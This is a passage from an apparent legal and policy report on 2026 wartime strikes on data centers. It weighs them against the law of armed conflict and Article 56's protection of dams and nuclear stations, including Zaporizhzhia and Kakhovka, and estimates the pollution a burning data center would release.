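Russia's Defense Ministry has justified the strikes in several ways. On September 26 it said that the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". A day later it accused Kyivstar and another provider, Omega Telecom, of supplying Ukrainian forces with high-speed internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). On October 6 it said the aim was to disrupt communications, military logistics and troop control. By December it described its targets as fuel, transport, telecommunications and logistics infrastructure used "in the interests of" Ukraine's forces (translated from Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря*, 2026).

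The first three versions describe real military functions, which would meet the effective contribution test. The December wording is much looser and could cover almost any telecom company in a country at war.

Russia's claim is more plausible than Iran's in that Ukraine's forces are fighting on their own territory and may well depend on domestic networks, while the known Pentagon cloud regions are far from Dubai. But the claim has to be true of each building. In its reported statements, the ministry names companies but not the military systems or units they served, and it is hard to see what a television platform or a small web host contributed to troop control.

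The ministry's publicity also weakens its case. On September 27 it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", with the comment "Mandatory!" Its formal statement applied the phrase to Ukrainian soldiers, but ordinary residents of Kyiv had also lost internet access.

Other observers see a different purpose. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded on September 25 that the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). On this view, the strikes were meant to weaken the economy. MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshanskyi, believes Russia wants to disrupt businesses and spread panic. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha accused Moscow of trying to cut off the networks that carry air raid alerts.

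Olshanskyi and Sybiha are not neutral, and an attack can have both military and economic purposes. But if Russia had no military reason for a particular strike, economic damage and panic could not count as the definite military advantage the law requires.

Ukraine's backups also limited what Russia could gain. Besides the spare sites that Datagroup used, Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to the Ukrainian president, said in September that such strikes could not completely cut the country off from the internet.

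### Ukraine's strikes on Russian companies

Ukraine hit five sites in eleven days. The dates and places in the table come from *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The companies have disclosed little about the damage, although Yandex has confirmed some of it.

| Date | Site | Company | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
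| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire and complete shutdown of a site with two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules knocked out |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Damage to a data center and AI hub, extent undisclosed |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Damage to a data center serving the network, extent undisclosed |

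Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones used at Kaluga, described the site as Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. That capacity could power about 42,000 H100 chips if the site contained nothing else, but a general cloud facility uses much of its power for ordinary servers.

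The facilities hit in October accounted for roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The figure comes from the newspaper's own October 12 article, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites.

Yandex had regularly practiced shutting down one of its six main data centers and moving the work to the other five, but it had not prepared for strikes on three of them in four days. Operators in both Russia and the Gulf had assumed in their backup plans that most sites would survive. An attacker that can hit several sites at once can therefore do much more damage than one would expect from the number of backups.

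The outages affected much more than Yandex's own taxis, payments and email. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) described problems at Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg, on news sites and in apps that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. Some Russian arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings.

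Yandex reported no injuries at Vladimir, and nobody was hurt at Sasovo. The law on civilian harm is least settled for strikes like these, which caused very large losses of service but few known physical injuries. The clearest exception is the failure of the blood sugar monitors, because an attacker would have to count any foreseeable injury to patients. Meduza, however, reported only the loss of access.

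By November 10, Yandex had restored access to 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud. It permanently lost the remaining 2.84 percent, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

The hardware will take longer to replace. Experts quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected replacement to take about six months, while some interviewed by the Associated Press spoke of years. Sanctions may make the AI chips especially hard to replace, since Russia's AI industry was already struggling to get them.

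### Retaliation, bots and AI

Kyiv described the Yandex strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. That does not help its legal case, because Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, to which both countries are parties, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Retaliation could not justify the strikes if the Yandex sites were civilian, and Ukraine did not need to invoke it if they were military objectives.

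Ukraine has made a better legal argument about other targets. When it struck Russian warehouses earlier in the year, President Volodymyr Zelensky said they supplied "sanctioned components for drone production and navigation equipment". According to Just Security's guide to civilian infrastructure, the warehouses were lawful targets if this was true.

After the Yandex strikes, Zelensky said there was "less hatred and provocations" on social media because there were fewer bots. Cybersecurity experts reported that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 percent of its usual level. Unless those bots supported military operations, less online abuse is a political or psychological gain rather than a military one.

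A third possible reason for the strikes is to slow Russia's AI development. The headline of CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) gives this reason for the Sberbank strike, and Yandex used the supercomputers at the damaged sites to train its models. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Russian activist group Internet Protection Society, thinks the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". But he is describing an effect of the strikes, and Kyiv reportedly explained them as retaliation. Slowing a rival's AI industry would not be enough to justify the strikes legally anyway. Ukraine would need to show that the chips were doing military work or soon would be.

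Russia requires companies to keep their data in the country, so military suppliers that need cloud computing have few foreign alternatives, and some may well use Yandex. Ukraine might be able to show that they do, but it would have to show this for the data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir individually.

The strikes on three Yandex sites within four days suggest that the target may have been the whole company. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* raises a similar concern about Ukraine's campaign against the online retailer Wildberries. Ukraine announced an operation against Wildberries' payment systems and contact centers in the same campaign as its warehouse strikes. Payment systems have nothing to do with drone parts, so the Lieber Institute infers that the campaign was aimed at the whole enterprise. The evidence that Ukraine targeted the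 whole company is weaker for Yandex, because all three sites were the same type of facility.

### Milanovic and Schmitt's assessment

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian strikes. Milanovic and Schmitt are both professors of international law, and Schmitt also co-wrote Just Security's Gulf analysis. According to Koleda (2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, they think Ukraine's strikes may have violated the law of armed conflict because Ukraine had not confirmed any military use of the sites.

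According to the headline of Koleda's article on ANNA News, a partisan Russian site, Ukraine is breaking international law, but in the text Koleda reports only that the strikes may conflict with it. Koleda also focuses on Ukraine, although Milanovic and Schmitt discuss both governments' justifications.

The more cautious conclusion is reasonable because a government does not have to publish its intelligence before an attack, and doing so could expose its sources. The legal test is what the commander reasonably believed on the information available, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that a strike was unlawful. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether a strike was lawful. This also applies to the Russian strikes and the Gulf strikes.

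Inspection could provide some of the missing evidence. If inspectors had recently examined the Sasovo site and found no military workloads, Ukraine would have found it much harder to justify the attack. The finding would have made less difference if Ukraine's main purpose was to punish Russia for its own strikes.

### How companies and governments responded

Yandex responded by sharing the risk with its customers and making its equipment harder to find. On October 11 it changed its user agreement so that it is not liable for drone and missile attacks. It advised customers to arrange spare capacity with competitors, including VK Cloud. A week later, Ukraine hit the data center serving VKontakte, which belongs to the same group as VK Cloud.

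Yandex then moved all three supercomputers to a new location and withdrew its revenue forecast. It has also opened new availability zones at secret locations and made backups the default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. A system of declared facilities would instead require companies to disclose their locations. A company that has just lost half its main data centers will want strong guarantees before it puts a supercomputer's address on an international register.

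Amazon urged its Gulf customers to back up their data in other regions. Abuwasel doubts cloud companies can recover their losses from the attacking states, and thinks Gulf courts may make them refund their customers. If so, the companies have a financial interest in better protection. The simplest protection is to spread data across borders, but local storage laws can prevent this.

Ukraine's government concentrated on practical defense. Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi said that "all infrastructure is at risk" until the war ends and that the military command had discussed how to protect data centers. Sybiha's objection about air raid alerts concerned Russia's aims and did not depend on any special legal status for data centers.

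The available responses from the United Nations come from advisers and researchers, who cannot create customary law. Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026) reports a UN adviser's view that data centers are the new front line and that Europe should slow down its plans for "AI factories", its large public computing centers. UNIDIR, a UN research institute, warns that civilian staff at a data center could lose their protection from attack if their work amounts to direct participation in hostilities.

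### What the strikes mean for customary law

Nothing in the events of 2026 supports the claim that customary law already protects data centers as a class. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have attacked data centers, and the United States or Israel apparently has too.

Older practice on communications networks is no more helpful. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut a British company's undersea telegraph cables to disrupt Spanish military communications. The company's Spanish concessions required it to carry official messages. As Abuwasel recounts, an arbitral tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed the company no compensation. A cloud company that hosts government work is in a similar position, and the ruling suggests that private ownership would not protect it.

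The strikes do less to weaken the ordinary protection of civilian objects. Russia and Iran both claimed that their targets served the enemy's military, which implies that a data center without such a role may not be attacked. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach by appealing to an exception within the rule. This reasoning applies less easily to Ukraine's appeal to retaliation, because the rule on civilian objects has no exception for retaliation.

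The standard of proof is more vulnerable. If governments come to accept a company's name and a general reference to military use as sufficient proof, the presumption that an object is civilian when its status is in doubt will protect very little.

Some strategists already expect such attacks to become normal. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, sees the Yandex strikes as a sign that belligerents will now treat data centers as legitimate targets, and expects attacks on them even in conflicts short of war. These attacks are militarily attractive because a drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. A new immunity would therefore have to come from an agreement, and the states negotiating it might include several that have already found these attacks useful.

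## How Article 56 protects dams and nuclear power stations

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I is the closest existing model for a rule protecting declared compute. It prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when an army is using them, if the attack may release floodwater or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. A data center loses its immunity from attack as soon as it becomes a military objective under Article 52(2), but a nuclear power station that becomes one usually remains protected.

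### What the article covers

The article protects only three kinds of "works or installations containing dangerous forces": dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations. Chemical plants and oil refineries can also poison a city, but they have only the ordinary protection of civilian objects. So do uranium enrichment plants, such as those that Israel and the United States bombed in Iran in June 2025. The ICRC's *How humanitarian law applies to armed conflict and nuclear power plants* suggests that warring states could agree to extend the article's protection to chemical plants and refineries.

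Article 56 prohibits an attack only if it may release the dangerous forces and the release may cause severe civilian losses. It therefore does not prohibit an attack on a dam with an empty reservoir, or a small strike on a storage shed far from a reactor. The drafters kept these conditions because they did not want to give a dam immunity from attacks that were unlikely to breach it.

The ban also covers other military objectives "at or in the vicinity of" the protected works. An ammunition depot beside a reactor is one example, since a bomb aimed at the depot could miss or set off a larger explosion. The article gives no distance for "vicinity". In practice the distance depends partly on the weapon, because heavy artillery endangers a reactor much further from the target than a small guided missile does.

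This special protection adds to the ordinary rules. If an exception removes it, the attacker must still comply with the rules on proportionality and precautions, and must take "all practical precautions" to avoid a release.

### Why the word "may" matters

Under the proportionality rule, a large enough military advantage can justify considerable civilian harm. Article 56 does not allow this comparison. Zeith and Giorgou, legal advisers at the ICRC, explain in *Dangerous forces* that the ban applies however valuable the target is, unless one of the exceptions is met.

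Article 56 differs most from the proportionality rule when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose an attack on a military objective beside a dam has a one-in-fifty chance of breaching the dam, and a breach would drown 5,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives. The law doesn't require this calculation, but a commander applying proportionality might think a very important target justified the risk. Under Article 56, the attack is unlawful however important the target is, because it may breach the dam and a breach would kill thousands.

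Zeith and Giorgou put the burden on the attacker, who must establish that the attack cannot cause a release and severe losses. They list the facts that bear on this:

- the weapons and methods the attacker plans to use;
- the condition of the plant and its safety systems, including its outside power supply;
- whether enough qualified staff are still at work;
- how much radioactive material or water could escape;
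- how many people live nearby and how well they could be warned or evacuated.

An attacker will seldom know all of this about an enemy's power station, and Zeith and Giorgou conclude that in that case the attacker must refrain. They also count deaths from radiation years later, and deaths from contaminated food and water.

The drafting history supports a slightly less strict reading. The drafters spoke of leaving out attacks "not likely" to release the dangerous forces, which suggests that a very remote possibility of release might not trigger the ban. The two readings lead to the same result for a direct strike on a working reactor, but they could differ for a precise strike on a target several hundred meters away.

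### How the protection ends

The article has a separate test for each kind of object:

- **A dam or dyke** loses its special protection only if someone uses it for something other than its normal function, and that use gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations.
- **A nuclear power station** loses it only if it supplies electric power in regular, significant and direct support of military operations.
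- **A nearby military objective** loses it only if the enemy uses it in regular, significant and direct support of military operations.

In every case, an attack must also be the only feasible way to end the support.

The normal function of a dam or dyke is to hold back water, or to be ready to hold it back. A dyke used only for this purpose cannot lose its special protection. An army uses a dyke for something else if it builds the dyke into a fortified line or moves supplies along a road on top. Some delegates at the drafting conference remained uneasy about this because many dykes carry roads.

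The same reasoning applies to hydroelectric dams. Storing water to drive turbines does not make a dam a target, even if the army depends on the electricity. The powerhouse is a separate object and, if it is a military objective, the rule for objectives near a dam applies to it. An attacker who wants to cut the power must therefore aim at the generators, and may do so only if the attack meets the test for nearby objectives. Generators farther from the dam are easier to hit without endangering it.

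Zeith and Giorgou explain the three adjectives, all of which must apply. Support is *regular* if it is continuous or at least frequent, so an occasional delivery of power does not count. It is *significant* if it has a real and sizable effect on the military operation, and *direct* if the link between the support and its effect is close and immediate.

Article 56's threshold for losing protection is much higher than the "effective contribution to military action" in Article 52(2), which need not be direct. Supplying electricity to a command post can make a conventional power plant a lawful target, but it would not normally remove a nuclear plant's special protection.

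### The shared grid and the weapons factory

Most power stations feed a grid that pools the output of many plants. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt nuclear station feeds a 20,000-megawatt grid, and an air base takes 20 megawatts from that grid. No one can say that the base's electricity comes from the nuclear station. Zeith and Giorgou conclude that supplying such a grid is not direct support, even if the armed forces rely on it.

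They take the same view of a nuclear station that powers weapons factories, because its electricity supports military operations only indirectly, through the factories. But the drafters' report treated the production of arms, ammunition and military equipment as direct support. It excluded only the production of civilian goods that armed forces might also use, except in very unusual circumstances.

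The ICRC's reading fits the wording better, because the article refers to support of military *operations*. But a state that wanted to attack could cite the drafters' explanation. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because the attacker must also show that attacking the plant is the only feasible way to end the support. A weapons factory is an ordinary military objective, so an attacker can usually bomb the factory instead of the reactor.

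Electricity also has to leave the station through power lines. If a dedicated line runs from a reactor to a military radar, the support is probably direct, but the attacker can cut the line instead of attacking the station. If the station feeds a shared grid, there is no single line to cut, but the support is not direct. It is hard to think of a realistic case in which a nuclear station meets both conditions.

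Zeith and Giorgou would also expect the attacker to consider giving a warning with a time limit, which the law requires before an attack on a hospital that the enemy is misusing. Article 56 does not mention warnings, but an effective warning is a feasible alternative to an attack. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that only the highest levels of command should decide that a power station has lost its protection.

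Even then, an attack would rarely be lawful. The wind determines where radioactive material goes, so Zeith and Giorgou find it hard to imagine an attack that caused contamination and still satisfied the proportionality rule.

### What the owner must do

The article also requires the parties to "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives near a protected work. This is weaker than a ban, partly because a front line can move toward a power station that no one intended to defend. Zeith and Giorgou say that a commander who has to place a military objective in the area should, where feasible, put it near the station rather than inside it.

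The defender may protect the works with weapons, and the enemy may not attack those defenses as long as the defenders use them only to respond to attacks on the protected works and the weapons are capable only of repelling such attacks. The drafters did not list permitted weapons, but they made clear that the defenders may not have weapons able to strike enemy forces passing some distance away.

Few weapons fit that description. An anti-aircraft missile that protects a reactor can also shoot down a bomber on its way to another target, and the crew may not be able to tell in time where the bomber is headed. Zeith and Giorgou accept light individual weapons and anti-aircraft defenses, and think that defenders may fire back at artillery that is shelling the plant. In a study of states' reservations to the Protocol, Gaudreau cites a less optimistic view from the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven,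 who thought the most one could hope for was that the enemy would tolerate a defensive crew that avoided any misunderstanding about its purpose.

Whoever controls a nuclear power station must also keep it safe. According to Zeith and Giorgou, this includes maintaining the backup generators, letting staff reach their posts, protecting them from coercion, and shutting the plant down if it can no longer operate safely. The authorities should also prepare for failure, for instance by setting up an early warning system and distributing iodine tablets in advance.

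### Markings, lists and further agreements

A state may mark a protected work with three bright orange circles in a row. The ICRC's original draft proposed a different sign, oblique red bands on a white background, which the Geneva Conventions already used for hospital zones. Some delegates objected, and the conference postponed the choice.

Marking is voluntary, and an unmarked dam has the same protection as a marked one. The ICRC's commentary also recommends giving the enemy a list of protected works and their locations through a neutral state or an organization such as the ICRC. This list resembles the register of declared compute, except that a dam's protection does not depend on being listed.

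Paragraph 6 urges states to make further agreements to protect objects containing dangerous forces. India and Pakistan, neither of which is a party to the Protocol, have such an agreement for their nuclear installations. The parties to a conflict can also set up a demilitarized zone under Article 60, either in peacetime or during the war. They define its boundaries and, if necessary, how to supervise it. Normally all troops and mobile weapons must leave, and all activity linked to the military effort must stop. The parties have to agree on how to interpret that last condition.

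If one side commits a serious breach, the other is released from the agreement and the zone loses its status. Zeith and Giorgou recommend a warning first, where possible, to give the offender time to correct the breach. If the zone lost its status, a power station inside it would still be protected by Article 56, but a data center would have only the ordinary rules on civilian objects.

### Reprisals and criminal liability

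A reprisal is a normally illegal act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Article 56 prohibits reprisals against protected works and nearby military objectives. If Russia illegally destroyed a Ukrainian dam, Ukraine could not lawfully destroy a Russian one in response.

Article 85 makes some violations of Article 56 grave breaches, which are war crimes, and states must prosecute or extradite suspects. Unlike other violations of Article 56, a grave breach requires that the attacker acted wilfully, knowing that the attack would cause *excessive* civilian deaths, injuries or damage. The attack must also have caused death or serious injury.

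Proportionality therefore matters again for criminal liability. A commander who shells a reactor building without causing a leak may have violated Article 56, but has not committed this grave breach if nobody was hurt. Deliberately misusing the orange circles can also be a grave breach, for example if an army puts them on an ordinary command post to deceive the enemy.

### Civil wars and customary law

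Article 56 applies only in wars between states, and only as far as the Protocol binds them. Article 15 of Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, contains a parallel rule. It covers the same three kinds of works under the same two conditions and has no exceptions, but it does not extend to nearby military objectives.

States outside these treaties are bound by customary law. The standard statement of that law is Rule 42 of the ICRC's study of custom, which requires "particular care" when a belligerent attacks such works or other installations near them. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) explain in *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* that a dam or power station may be attacked if it qualifies as a military objective. They found that many military manuals repeat the detailed treaty rules, and that some states prohibit such attacks altogether in their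 manuals or legislation. But they did not conclude that the treaty ban had become custom.

| Rule | Where it applies | Dangerous attack on a nuclear station that is a military objective | Nearby military objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 56, Additional Protocol I | Wars between states that are parties | Prohibited, with a narrow exception | Same ban, with a narrow exception |
| Article 15, Additional Protocol II | Civil wars that meet the treaty's threshold | Prohibited, with no exception | Not covered |
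| Customary Rule 42 | All armed conflicts | Allowed with particular care, if proportionate | Allowed with particular care, if proportionate |

The gap between the first and last rows is large. Particular care affects how a commander plans an attack, chooses weapons and weighs the risk, but it does not make the target immune from attack. Customary law has therefore not adopted the main feature of Article 56, even though the treaty is almost fifty years old and the dangers of a burst dam are obvious. A rule for data centers would start with much less support than Article 56 did.

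### Why the list stayed short

Article 56 was one of the harder articles to draft. Delegates reached general agreement only when they limited the special protection to dams, dykes, nuclear power stations and nearby military objectives. The main difficulty was deciding when the protection should end. With only three kinds of works to cover, they could write a specific test for each. The responsible committee then adopted the article by consensus in March 1975, and the full conference finished the Protocol in 1977.

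A longer list would have needed either more tests or vaguer ones. For example, the test for dams would make little sense for a refinery, because supplying an army with fuel may be one of the refinery's normal functions.

Military planners could also accept the short list because it restricted them little. NATO's Military Committee reviewed the new rules in October 1977. NATO's *Humanitarian Law* (1977) acknowledged that Article 56 was new and would protect some previously lawful targets, but observed that dams and dykes were hard to breach with conventional weapons and would only occasionally be targets. Nuclear power stations were still relatively rare, and there were more of them in the West than in the Warsaw Pact countries. The committee found the article "militarily acceptable".

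NATO thus gave up a few targets that it seldom expected to attack, in return for protection for nuclear power stations, of which its members had more. The same reasoning might appeal to the United States, which has far more data centers than any rival. However, a drone can disable a data center much more easily than a 1970s bomber could breach a dam, so attackers would give up more by agreeing to protect data centers.

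### The American, British and French objections

The American military later judged Article 56 much more harshly than NATO had. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that it had "so many defects, both in concept and in drafting" that it was militarily unacceptable, and asked for a reservation. Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* collects these objections. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the article one of the Protocol's more serious problems because it would unreasonably restrict attacks on certain dams, dykes and power stations.

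Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser in the late 1980s, argued that the drafters had ignored how modern grids work. No one can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular customer, which in his view made the exception unworkable. The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, which Zeith and Giorgou treat as a reason to keep the station protected.

His second criticism was that the exception for nuclear stations considers only their electricity. A station that also produced plutonium for nuclear weapons would keep its special protection, however important the plutonium was to the enemy. This objection is stronger because nothing in the article's wording avoids the problem. A rule for compute facilities would have the same flaw if it listed only one kind of military use as grounds for losing protection, because every other kind would stay protected,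 including uses its drafters had not foreseen.

The United States also opposes the ban on reprisals because it thinks the threat of reprisals is a deterrent that protects civilians. But it supports the principle that belligerents should not attack demilitarized zones they have agreed on. Its objection is therefore to immunity that applies automatically to every enemy power station, and need not extend to immunity it has negotiated for particular sites.

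Britain and France joined the Protocol but attached declarations to Article 56. They said they could not promise absolute protection to works that may contribute to the enemy's war effort, or to the people defending such works, but they promised to take all the precautions that the Protocol requires.

Gaudreau considers these declarations serious reservations that undermine the article. "War effort" is much broader than regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and almost any large power station contributes to a war effort in some way. Under the British and French terms, a nuclear station therefore has little more than the protection of an ordinary object plus a duty of care, which is close to Rule 42.

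Britain separately reserved a right to take reprisals in response to serious violations. That reservation covers Articles 51 to 55 but not Article 56, so it does not directly affect the ban on reprisals against dams and reactors.

Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, also declared that the Protocol does not regulate nuclear weapons. Gaudreau reads these declarations as exempting nuclear weapons only from the Protocol's new rules, so older customary law still applies to them. Since NATO described Article 56 as a new rule, these states could argue that it does not restrict a nuclear strike on a power station.

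Different commitments also complicate joint operations. NATO's review warned that a commander from one country could order an attack that a subordinate's country prohibited. An immunity for data centers that bound Germany but not the United States would create the same problem.

### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so their war is the clearest test of Article 56. Russian forces captured the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, on March 4, 2022. A training building caught fire during the fighting. Russia then kept troops and military vehicles at the site. Shelling repeatedly damaged the station in the summer and fall of 2022, and each side blamed the other.

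Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear sites, have been based at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station since September 2022. They have reported damage, explosions and military equipment, but the agency has generally not said who fired. In April 2024 drones hit the site, including the dome over one of the reactors, and Russia and Ukraine again blamed each other. The inspectors' permanent presence did not prevent attacks or settle who was responsible for them.

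Neither side has a good legal argument for attacking the reactors. They stopped generating electricity in September 2022, so the exception for power stations that supply military operations cannot apply while they are shut down. The exception for nearby military objectives is more relevant. If Russian artillery regularly fired from the site, Ukraine could argue that the guns had lost their special protection. But Ukraine would have to show that it could not stop the fire any other way, and it would still have to avoid a release of radiation.

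Russia's military presence at the plant is also difficult to reconcile with Article 56. The article allows guards with suitable defensive weapons, but vehicles parked in turbine halls do not defend the plant. Russia should at least have tried to keep them elsewhere.

A shut-down reactor still needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need electricity. On September 23, 2025, the Zaporizhzhia station lost all outside power for the tenth time in the war. It ran on diesel generators for a month, until technicians repaired the lines under local ceasefires the IAEA helped arrange. Article 56 does not clearly cover power lines or substations far from the station, although cutting enough of them can endanger the fuel.

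No major release of radiation had occurred by then, but Article 56 probably deserves little of the credit. Russia holds the station and wants to keep it, Ukraine wants it back, and contamination would harm both. The article did provide a basis for diplomacy. In May 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, presented five principles to the UN Security Council, including no attack from or against the plant and no storage of heavy weapons there, but he did not obtain a signed agreement from the two sides. The ceasefires for repairs were much narrower, and they worked because the two armies' needs coincided for a few weeks.

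### The Kakhovka dam

The Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro River broke on June 6, 2023, while Russian forces controlled it. The flood covered towns and farmland on both banks and killed at least dozens of people. The breach also drained the reservoir that supplied cooling water to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, although the station had a separate cooling pond and its operators later drilled wells.

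Ukraine accused Russia of blowing up the dam to obstruct a Ukrainian offensive, and Russia blamed Ukraine. Most outside analysts have blamed Russia, because Russian troops had access to the dam and an explosion inside it fits the evidence best. A less common explanation is that earlier damage and a very high water level caused the collapse.

If Russia blew up the dam, it almost certainly violated Article 56. The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offense or defense, and flooding a river valley to stop an advancing army fits that definition. None of the exceptions would apply, because they cover works that support the enemy's operations, and Russia held the dam. If neglect caused the collapse, it was probably not an attack, but Russia may have broken its duty to protect civilians under its control.

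An earlier case at the dam is harder to judge. In 2022, Russian forces used the road across it to supply their troops around Kherson, and Ukraine struck the road with rockets. Carrying military traffic is not a dam's normal function, and the support may well have been regular, significant and direct. Ukraine would then have needed to show that striking the road was the only feasible way to stop the traffic. But Article 56 did not prohibit the strikes if the rockets could damage the road and had no realistic chance of breaching the dam.

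Kakhovka shows the limits of Article 56 more clearly than Zaporizhzhia does. The article explicitly covers dams, Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the treaty, and the danger to people downstream was obvious. If the usual account is right, a government destroyed the dam anyway because it expected a military benefit.

### Attacks near operating reactors

Both sides also fought close to working reactors in 2025. On August 24, Russian forces shot down a drone at the Kursk nuclear station. The drone exploded and damaged a transformer, and the operator halved one reactor's output. Russia blamed Ukraine. On September 25, a drone came down about 800 meters from the South Ukraine station. On October 7, another hit a cooling tower at Russia's Novovoronezh station, and Russia again accused Ukraine. None of these incidents released radiation.

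Whether they violated Article 56 depends on facts that are not public. A drone that crashes after air defenses hit it may have been headed somewhere else. A small drone cannot easily break through a reactor's containment, so an attacker might argue that no release was possible. Under the ICRC's approach, the attacker would also have to account for the risk to transformers, pumps and other equipment that keeps the reactor cool.

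In November 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister accused Russia of striking substations that supply two operating nuclear power stations, Khmelnytskyi and Rivne. Zeith and Giorgou recommend attacking the distribution network instead of a reactor, which is sensible when the aim is to cut power to a military user. But a reactor also receives electricity through the grid, so the attacker has to know which lines its safety systems depend on.

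The war that began in February 2026 involved two more countries with operating nuclear stations, Iran (Bushehr) and the UAE (Barakah). Article 56 did not apply to either station as a treaty rule, because the United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol. Only the ordinary rules and Rule 42 protected the stations, and they would allow an attack in some circumstances.

States outside the treaty may still be reluctant to attack reactors. In June 2025 an Israeli military spokesman said Israel had struck the Bushehr nuclear plant, but the military then withdrew the statement as a mistake. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has claimed responsibility for the flood at the Kakhovka dam or the shelling at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, but Russia announced its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and joked about them. The reluctance to be seen attacking a reactor probably comes more from fear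 of radiation than from Article 56, since Israel has never accepted that article.

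## Whether the reasons for protecting dams and reactors apply to data centers

Article 56 protects dams and reactors because of what an attack could release. A burning data center releases smoke, fuel and chemicals, but these mainly endanger the surrounding neighborhood. The case for protecting declared compute therefore has to rest on other reasons, such as the civilians who rely on it, the stability of an inspection agreement or the risk of a wider war. These reasons apply to different kinds of facilities.

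### What a burning data center releases

CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from a British group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17. It notes that coverage has focused on lost services and that many data centers stand in populated areas. No one appears to have published measurements of the pollution from these attacks, so the quantities here are rough estimates for a 300-megawatt campus.

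The largest item is diesel for the backup generators. They burn about 270 liters per megawatt-hour, so running the whole campus for a day takes nearly 2 million liters. Operators commonly store enough for one or two days. A training site may store less, because an interrupted run can resume from a saved copy. For comparison, the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which exploded in 2005, could hold about 270 million liters. The explosion injured 43 people and killed no one, partly because it happened early on a Sunday.

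The batteries are more toxic. They power the site for the few minutes the generators take to start, and five minutes at 300 megawatts requires 25 megawatt-hours. In laboratory tests, burning lithium-ion cells gave off 20 to 200 milligrams of hydrogen fluoride, a poisonous and corrosive gas, per watt-hour. If every cell burned, they would release between 0.5 and 5 metric tons. The release would probably last hours, and hot smoke would carry much of the gas upward, so staff, firefighters and close neighbors would face the most danger. Some AI campuses also have much larger batteries to steady their power supply, and a fire there would be worse.

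Water, often mixed with glycol, cools many new AI servers, and the chillers that cool the water contain refrigerant. At roughly 0.3 kilograms per kilowatt of cooling, the campus would hold about 90 metric tons of refrigerant. Many refrigerants are strong greenhouse gases but not very poisonous unless they burn. Some operators instead immerse servers in fluids containing PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals. International Fire and Safety Journal's *Report says data centres may add to PFAS pollution pressures* describes how these fluids break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which it links to reproductive health risks.

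Smoke is the hardest part to estimate. The campus's 200,000 chips would need about 25,000 servers weighing roughly 130 kilograms each, or 3,250 metric tons in all. Most of that is metal, but the plastic, cables and circuit boards can produce hydrogen chloride, dioxins and particles containing heavy metals when they burn.

Water used to fight a fire can carry pollution much farther than smoke can. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel in 1986, waterworks along 900 kilometers of the Rhine had to stop taking in water, according to the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine. A data center contains nothing comparable to the pesticides stored in that warehouse, but its diesel or PFAS could reach a river in the same way. The commission recommends that industrial sites retain the water used to fight fires, and this would make sense for data centers too.

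| Event | What burned or escaped | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on a 300-megawatt data center (estimate) | Up to 4 million liters of diesel, 25 megawatt-hours of batteries, 90 metric tons of refrigerant | Probably nearby streets and waterways |
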